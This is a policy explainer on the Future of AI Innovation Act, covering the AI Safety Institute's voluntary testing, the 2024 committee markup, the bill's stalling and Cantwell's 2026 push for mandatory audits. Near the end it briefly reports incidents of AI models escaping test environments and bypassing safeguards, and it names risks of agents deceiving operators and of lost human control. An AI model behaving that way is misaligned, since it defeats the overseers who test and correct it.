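Federal agencies could have run prize competitions on subjects including microchips, ship propulsion, fentanyl detection and AI interpretability. The April text required at least three competitions or similar investments within a year of the government setting its priorities. The substitute required none, though the committee still said in its July release that the bill "Creates Grand Challenge Prize Competitions".

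The bill would have doubled the number of critical technical experts NIST could hire under a special authority, from 15 to 30. According to *The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024*, the Senate Commerce Committee's summary of the April text, the bill would also have extended that authority from 2027 to 2035. The Future of Life Institute read the figure of 30 as a limit on the AI Safety Institute's staff and called it extremely restrictive. But the quota applied to all of NIST and covered only these special appointments, so the AI Safety Institute could have hired other people in the ordinary way.

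### Was there any money?

Neither text authorized a sum for the Institute or the testbeds. Congress must still appropriate authorized money in a spending bill, but a figure in law helps an agency's supporters argue for funding. The House's rival bill, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, authorized $10 million for a similar center in fiscal year 2025, an amount the Future of Life Institute considered insufficient.

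An amendment by Young added the only dollar amounts in S. 4178. It would have created a nonprofit foundation to support NIST, and NIST could have transferred between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year to the foundation from funds Congress had already authorized. The Congressional Budget Office's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024) found no effect on direct spending or revenue, and did not estimate how much the bill's programs would cost if Congress funded them.

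The substitute version of the bill required NIST to reimburse the Energy Department for using its laboratories' computers and staff, unless officials waived the rule. Testing the largest models takes a lot of computing power, so the Institute might have had the legal right to use a supercomputer but not the budget.

### If a test found something dangerous

For example, a developer might offer an unreleased model for testing, and testers at a national laboratory might find that it can break into a power plant's control system without human help.

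The developer would have set most of the terms of testing. The bill did not specify how early a developer had to offer a model, whether it had to supply the version it planned to sell, or whether testers could examine the model with its safeguards switched off. A developer could also have declined to answer questions, because the bill did not require anyone to disclose trade secrets or confidential business information.

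After the test, the Institute could have explained the problem to the developer and used its blue team to suggest ways to reduce the danger. It could also have added the general lesson to its published best practices and offered to test the model again. But it could not have ordered a repair, delayed the release or fined the company. The developer could have released the model the next morning without breaking any rule in S. 4178, and any power to stop the release would have had to come from another law.

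Warning others would have been difficult too. The Department of Homeland Security helps protect the power grid, but the AI Safety Institute could not have given it material that the developer had marked confidential. The Future of Life Institute wanted a national security exception so that Homeland Security and the Defense Department could learn of such a danger. The AI Safety Institute could have issued a warning that didn't identify the developer, but a finding about a single model is hard to aggregate, and a notice vague enough to conceal the developer might not have been much use to a power company.

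The Institute's lawyers might still have argued that they could share a test result as long as they withheld the developer's technical details, because the rule protected content that a company *provided* and the government would have produced the result itself. The bill does not settle this point. It is also unclear how the Energy Department's staff could have seen confidential material in their own laboratories, since the testbed section limited access to the company and NIST. In practice, officials would probably have asked the developer for permission, and a responsible developer would probably have given it.

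### Is voluntary testing enough?

Cantwell presented the voluntary design as a strength. In a Forbes video of the July 31 markup, she said the bill did "not include any new requirement on companies". She compared it to the standards behind the internet, which government and industry had developed together, and credited such collaboration for America's lead in innovation. The Congressional Budget Office also found that the bill imposed no mandates on the private sector. Inside Global Tech, a blog by lawyers at Covington, likewise described the April bill as being about innovation rather than regulation.

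Companies have a stronger reason to follow internet standards than to run AI safety tests, because a product that doesn't follow the standards won't connect to anything. A company that skips a safety test loses nothing comparable unless its customers insist on one. Banks and hospitals might insist, but they would need to know the results, and the sponsors had removed the provision for public reports on the tests. Developers could therefore have advertised good results and withheld bad ones.

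A better argument for starting with voluntary tests is that nobody can sensibly require companies to pass tests that don't exist yet. On the same day, the committee approved S. 3312, a bill from the Republican John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would have required organizations with the highest-impact AI systems to certify that they met federal testing standards, with civil penalties for violations. The Congressional Budget Office could not tell whether compliance would exceed its $200 million threshold for costly mandates, because the government had not written the standards. An institute that developed tests with willing companies could have supplied some of the knowledge such a law needed. The Center for AI Policy, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, supported both bills in *Four Bills Advance to Ensure Commonsense AI Governance and Innovation* (2024).

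Secrecy has a similar justification. A company is more likely to show the government an unreleased model if its competitors can't request the paperwork, and the Future of Life Institute accepted the public records exemption for that reason. It mainly objected that relying on voluntary cooperation would probably limit what the AI Safety Institute could achieve. Companies with the most to hide would have had the least reason to cooperate. It also criticized the use of indirect verbs such as "supporting" and "coordinating" to describe the AI Safety Institute's duties, and wanted that institute to be able to run tests itself.

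Cruz, by contrast, worried that the bill would lead to compulsory regulation. He said at the markup that it gave the Institute authority to make NIST's risk management framework, a set of voluntary guidelines, "the standard for regulating AI", and predicted that developers would have to carry out environmental assessments. The bill neither gave the Institute that authority nor required those assessments, and its sponsors had removed the April version's instruction to extend the framework to generative AI.

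But a regulator can later copy voluntary guidance into a rule, and a court can use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care. Cruz also feared that large AI companies would shape the rules to keep out smaller competitors. The consortium would have given companies of all sizes a formal role in the Institute's work, and Young's foundation could have accepted their donations on NIST's behalf. The Future of Life Institute, which wanted a stronger Institute, shared the concern about corporate money.

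The House bill addressed Cruz's first worry by barring federal and state governments from using information a company had given NIST under the bill to regulate that company. Cantwell's bill had no such clause. The Future of Life Institute called the House provision "highly risky" because it would have applied even when the information revealed a danger that needed urgent action.

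## Why did the Act not become law, and what has Cantwell proposed since?

The full Senate never voted on the Future of AI Innovation Act. The Commerce Committee approved it in July 2024, but a few Republican senators, including Cruz, kept it out of the year-end defense bill, which was its best chance of becoming law. Cantwell and Young brought it back in February 2026. That October, Cantwell went much further and proposed requiring companies to pass an independent audit before releasing their most advanced models.

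### A spring of canceled markups

The committee first planned to take up AI bills on May 1, 2024, less than two weeks after Cantwell introduced hers, but it postponed that markup because of the aviation bill. Axios (2024) reported that senators would vote on several AI bills, including Cantwell's, on May 22, but the committee never confirmed that meeting. DLA Piper's *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024), a law firm's summary, also records that the committee pulled the Future of AI Innovation Act from a markup scheduled for May.

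By June the AI bills were stuck behind Cantwell's bill on spectrum, the radio frequencies that the government divides among wireless companies, the military and other users. Cruz and Thune had a competing bill. Axios (2024) reported several explanations for the delay. Cruz said that the chair controls the markup, while J.D. Vance, then a senator on the committee, mostly blamed Schumer. A Senate aide said that Republicans unhappy about spectrum were "throwing sand in the gears". Young said that the spectrum negotiations had delayed the AI bills, and his account is probably the most reliable because he was a Republican who wanted the bills passed.

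Cantwell told reporters on July 11 that she wanted to mark up APRA and some AI bills together at the end of the month, according to Axios (2024). Only the AI bills made it onto the agenda.

### The letter and the amendments

On July 29, two days before the markup, more than 45 companies and advocacy groups sent the committee a letter urging it to approve Cantwell's bill. They wrote that without an organization like the AI Safety Institute, the United States risked losing its lead to countries that were developing their own AI tests and standards. Cantwell's office publicized the letter in the committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute*. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft were among the companies that endorsed the bill that week, according to Transformer, an AI policy newsletter.

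Their support is not strong evidence that the Institute would have made AI safer. The bill offered companies government help with testing and asked only for what they were willing to give. The letter also made a commercial case for the bill, quoting the Institute's argument that safety leads to trust and trust leads customers to adopt AI.

Cruz was negotiating with Cantwell over which bills the committee would consider and how to change them. He had filed dozens of amendments, enough to take up hours of the meeting, Axios reported. One, which had no co-sponsors, would have replaced the whole text of Cantwell's bill. It would have imposed a ten-year moratorium on AI regulations in Biden's executive order or in the AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the White House had published in 2022. It would also have required Congress to approve every major AI rule from the Commerce Department.

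### The markup of July 31

Ten of the 33 bills on the committee's agenda concerned AI, and the committee approved all ten. The results below come from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), and the sponsors' names come from DLA Piper.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Main purpose | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) | Cantwell, Young | Make the AI Safety Institute permanent | Voice |
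| CREATE AI Act (S. 2714) | Heinrich, Young | Give researchers and students shared computing resources | 19–7 |
| NSF AI Education Act (S. 4394) | Cantwell, Moran | Fund AI scholarships and fellowships | Voice |
| VET AI Act (S. 4769) | Hickenlooper, Capito | Write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators of AI | Voice |
| AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act (S. 3312) | Thune, Klobuchar | Set transparency and testing rules for high-impact AI | Voice |
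| TEST AI Act (S. 3162) | Luján, Thune | Set up government testbeds | Voice, in a block |
| Promoting US Leadership in Standards Act (S. 3849) | Warner, Blackburn | Support American work on technical standards | Voice, in a block |
| Small Business AI Training Act (S. 4487) | Cantwell, Moran | Provide AI training materials | Voice, in a block |
| Take It Down Act (S. 4569) | Cruz, Klobuchar | Criminalize publishing intimate images, real or AI-made, without consent | Voice, in a block |
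| AI Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act (S. 4596) | Young, Schatz | Inform the public about AI's benefits and risks | Voice, in a block |

Cantwell's education bill would have paid for undergraduate and graduate scholarships in AI and quantum computing, including the use of AI in farming and manufacturing. Her training bill called for materials that the Small Business Administration would have helped produce.

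A voice vote leaves no record of how each member voted, but the CREATE AI Act got a recorded vote. At least five Republicans must have supported it, because the Democratic side had only fourteen members. In *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024), Mintz judged that only the Take It Down Act would change substantive law, but the Thune–Klobuchar bill would have put binding duties on companies.

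Most of Cruz's proposals failed that day. The committee voted mostly along party lines against his proposal to delete the section establishing the Institute. It also rejected an amendment that would have stopped the president from regulating or overseeing AI without explicit permission from Congress.

### Cruz's case and section 304

In his opening statement, published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, Cruz accused large technology companies and the "Radical Left" of working together to have government agencies regulate AI. He argued that this would hurt entrepreneurs and help China. In remarks quoted by Transformer, he called AI's existential dangers "all theoretical" and mocked companies that asked the government to save them from their own products. He wanted Congress to pass narrow laws against specific harms and offered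 the Take It Down Act as a model.

He also objected, in remarks reported by MeriTalk, that Cantwell's bill used the powers Biden had given NIST to create "a radical AI Safety Institute run by White House political officials" and people from big tech. The bill did build on Biden's order, but it put the Institute inside NIST, not the White House.

Cruz won one substantial change, which became section 304 of the bill. Under the text printed by the Senate, the president would have had to issue a directive on AI and other automated systems within seven days of the bill becoming law. The directive would have barred federal agencies from adopting any rule, policy or guidance that would "require, recommend, promote, or encourage" any of thirteen ideas.

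Nine of the ideas were general statements about race and sex, such as that one race is superior to another or that the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist. Few federal AI policies recommended anything of the kind. The other four were about AI, and would have had more practical effect. An agency could not have encouraged:

- designing AI systems in an equitable way that prevents disparate impacts on protected groups;
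- changing the data that goes into a system for that purpose;
- assessing a system for disparate impact or equity before using it; or
- having agencies review a system's data to make sure it fits their own view of bias or misinformation and does not contradict the government's positions.

Because the bill relied on voluntary guidance, a ban on recommendations mattered nearly as much as a ban on requirements. If the Institute had found that a hiring tool rejected qualified women more often than equally qualified men, it could probably have published that result, but NIST could not have advised other developers to check for the same problem before selling their products. The April draft of APRA would have required large companies to do such checks. Section 304 applied only to agencies, so Congress could still have required these checks in a separate law.

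Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a data science professor at Brown University, said the amendment would "destroy the bill" and gut Biden's order, the White House's guidance to agencies and any future federal action on AI, according to IT Brew. He was right that it would have undone much of the government's work on discrimination by AI systems. But the rest of his claim goes too far, because section 304 would have left the bill's testbeds, weapons-related tests, prizes and international alliances alone.

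A spokesperson for the committee's Democrats said Cantwell had accepted the amendment to avoid giving Cruz a platform for "divisive rhetoric" and to keep the markup moving. The spokesperson expected "many opportunities to fix the legislation" later. The committee approved the bill that day, but section 304 was still in the text when Cantwell reported it to the Senate in December.

### The end of 2024

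With the election approaching, the sponsors needed a larger bill to attach theirs to. Schumer suggested adding some AI measures to a government funding bill in September and others to the annual defense bill in December, according to Mintz. The defense bill was the more promising option for the Institute. On September 20 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee filed a package of 93 amendments to it (Akin Gump, *Senate Leaders File NDAA Package with AI Provisions*, 2024). One of those leaders, the Republican Roger Wicker, also cosponsored Cantwell's bill.

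Hopes of making the Institute permanent rose again after the election. NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation* described members of both parties in both chambers as optimistic. Republicans were the most optimistic, and Representative Jay Obernolte of California said he was "very optimistic".

Axios (2024) reported on December 12 that lawmakers had hoped to put the Future of AI Innovation Act and other AI bills into must-pass legislation, but a few Senate Republicans, including Cruz, had refused. Cruz said he saw the bills as an extension of the Biden administration's regulatory approach.

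Congress passed the defense bill on December 18. Sokler, Hecht and colleagues (2024) observed in *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* that the bill's AI provisions included pilot programs for defense agencies and did not substantially regulate AI. Also on December 18, Cantwell reported S. 4178 to the Senate without the written report that often explains a bill, and it went on the legislative calendar as number 725, according to the U.S. Senate record. It died there when the Congress ended in early January.

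The Republican objections are documented, but the other likely causes are inferences. After the November election, Cruz knew he would chair the committee in January and that Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order, so he had little reason to compromise. The delay in the spring probably also hurt, because an earlier markup would have left more time to negotiate with Cruz and with the House, which had its own version of the bill. Section 304 may have made some Democrats less eager to pass the bill, but there is no sign that they blocked it.

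### New names for the Institute

Trump repealed Biden's order on January 20, 2025. The Institute remained, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year. Axios described the new name as a sign that the administration was moving away from AI safety and toward rapid growth of the technology.

Trump later ordered the government to call AI "super intelligence". Dinner (2026) covered the order at NASA in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*. By October 2026, CAISI had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

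Control of the center was also shifting toward the White House. Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help run it, and the administration planned to move three of its senior staff to the White House, according to a report by The Information summarized in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Cruz had warned in 2024 of an institute run by White House political officials. This came closer to happening under Trump, without Cantwell's bill, than under Biden.

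The 2024 bill might not have prevented it, because nothing in the bill guaranteed the Institute's independence from the White House.

### The fight over state laws

In 2025 Cruz, now chair, put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the Senate version of Trump's tax and spending bill. It would have barred states and cities from adopting rules aimed solely at AI systems, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Cruz said the United States needed the moratorium to stay ahead of China. Blackburn led a Republican effort to remove it, arguing that it would undermine laws such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. Cantwell, now the ranking member, joined her, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. House Republican leaders tried and failed to revive the idea in that year's defense bill.

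This can look inconsistent with APRA, since Cantwell had said at her own hearing in 2024 that a national privacy law needed preemption. Americans for Prosperity, which supported the moratorium, warned in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* that a "patchwork" of state laws would crush startups, much as Morgan Reed had warned about state privacy laws.

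APRA would have replaced state privacy laws with federal rules, while the moratorium would have suspended state AI rules without first creating comparable federal ones. Cantwell could therefore support APRA and oppose the moratorium without contradicting herself. But her record does not show a general commitment to letting states regulate technology, and she might well accept preemption again in exchange for strong federal rules.

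### The 2026 version of the bill

Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn reintroduced the Future of AI Innovation Act as S. 3952 in February 2026. The new bill would make CAISI permanent. Like the earlier bill, it would rely on voluntary standards and includes testbeds, prizes, public datasets and cooperation with allies. The Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*, still called CAISI the AI Safety Institute in one heading.

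The supporters quoted there included trade associations and groups that campaign for AI safety. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association gave the most concrete reason for acting, which was that Britain's AI Security Institute had ten times CAISI's staff and funding. Supporters also argued that the bill fit the Trump administration's own AI plans. As of early December 2026, the bill has not become law, and it will expire with this Congress in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

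### From voluntary tests to required audits

By September 2026, Cantwell was warning about "swarms" of autonomous AI agents and said Congress had "lost three years" on independent safety testing of the most advanced models (Schlosser, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell warns of autonomous AI 'swarms'*). Three years earlier, Ramayya Krishnan had asked Hickenlooper's subcommittee to have trusted third parties check AI developers' work, and Congress had indeed done little about it since. But Cantwell's bill would not have required any testing, so passing it in 2024 would have made up only part of the lost time.

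On October 7 she released a framework for regulating frontier AI, the most advanced models. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), she called for NIST to write enforceable standards and for companies to hold back covered models until an independent audit confirmed that the models complied. Government and outside experts would then keep testing the models. The table compares this framework with the version of S. 4178 that the committee approved in 2024.

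| Subject | 2024 bill | October 2026 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Voluntary | Enforceable |
| Before release | Companies may offer models for testing | Covered models must pass an independent audit |
| Later testing | Voluntary | Continuous, by government and outside experts |
| Disclosure | No duty on companies | Developers must publish risks and what they are doing about them |
| Safety incidents | No duty to report | Developers must report them |
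| Severe risks named | Weapons, attacks on infrastructure, autonomous cyberattacks | Similar threats, plus loss of human control, agents escaping tests and AI that improves itself |
| Penalties | None | Undecided |

NIST would still write the standards, but companies would have to follow them. A developer could not immediately release a model that failed its audit, as it could have under the 2024 bill. The framework also calls for special standards for open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, and for stricter oversight of models with dangerous capabilities. Beyond catastrophic risk, it covers children's use of AI, support for workers and human oversight of important decisions.

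According to Cantwell's announcement, she had promoted many of the six principles for years. This is true of support for workers, NIST's role and cooperation with allies. But mandatory audits are a change, since she had praised her 2024 bill for placing no new requirements on companies. Her emphasis on loss of human control is also new.

The framework is not yet a bill, and it leaves several hard choices open. A committee aide told Roll Call that penalties might be civil or criminal, depending on the violation, and that Cantwell would work them out with other senators (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Congress would have to give NIST new powers to enforce its standards or have another agency enforce them, and decide which models to cover and who may audit them. The aide suggested that tests for biological or nuclear weapons might need government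 experts, while private testers could check whether AI agents deceive their operators.

Cantwell has also sought Republican support. On October 13, she and Mike Rounds asked the White House to speed up work on standards and give CAISSI enough money and expertise to keep up with new models. Their letter, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach to AI*, cited "tens of thousands of incidents" in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped test environments, bypassed safeguards or otherwise behaved unexpectedly. Such incidents make it harder to argue, as Cruz did in 2024, that AI's gravest dangers are only theoretical, although they are not the catastrophes he meant.

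Cantwell's approach to China has changed too. Her 2024 bill would have barred China from its standards alliances until China met its trade commitments. In September 2026, she and 16 colleagues asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi Jinping on guardrails for frontier AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

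Democrats won both the Senate and the House in November 2026. Jenner & Block's *Democrats Flip the Senate* explains that the majority party's most senior member on a committee usually becomes its chair, so Cantwell could lead the Commerce Committee again from January. She may have to compete for control of AI legislation. Senate Democrats are debating how to pass AI rules quickly, and one senator has proposed a select committee on AI, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

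She would also need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and Trump's signature. Cruz has become more open to outside checks on AI and recently said he would like a role for "independent judges", Roll Call reported. But he also wants any federal standard to deal with differing state laws, and none of the six principles in Cantwell's framework mentions preemption.
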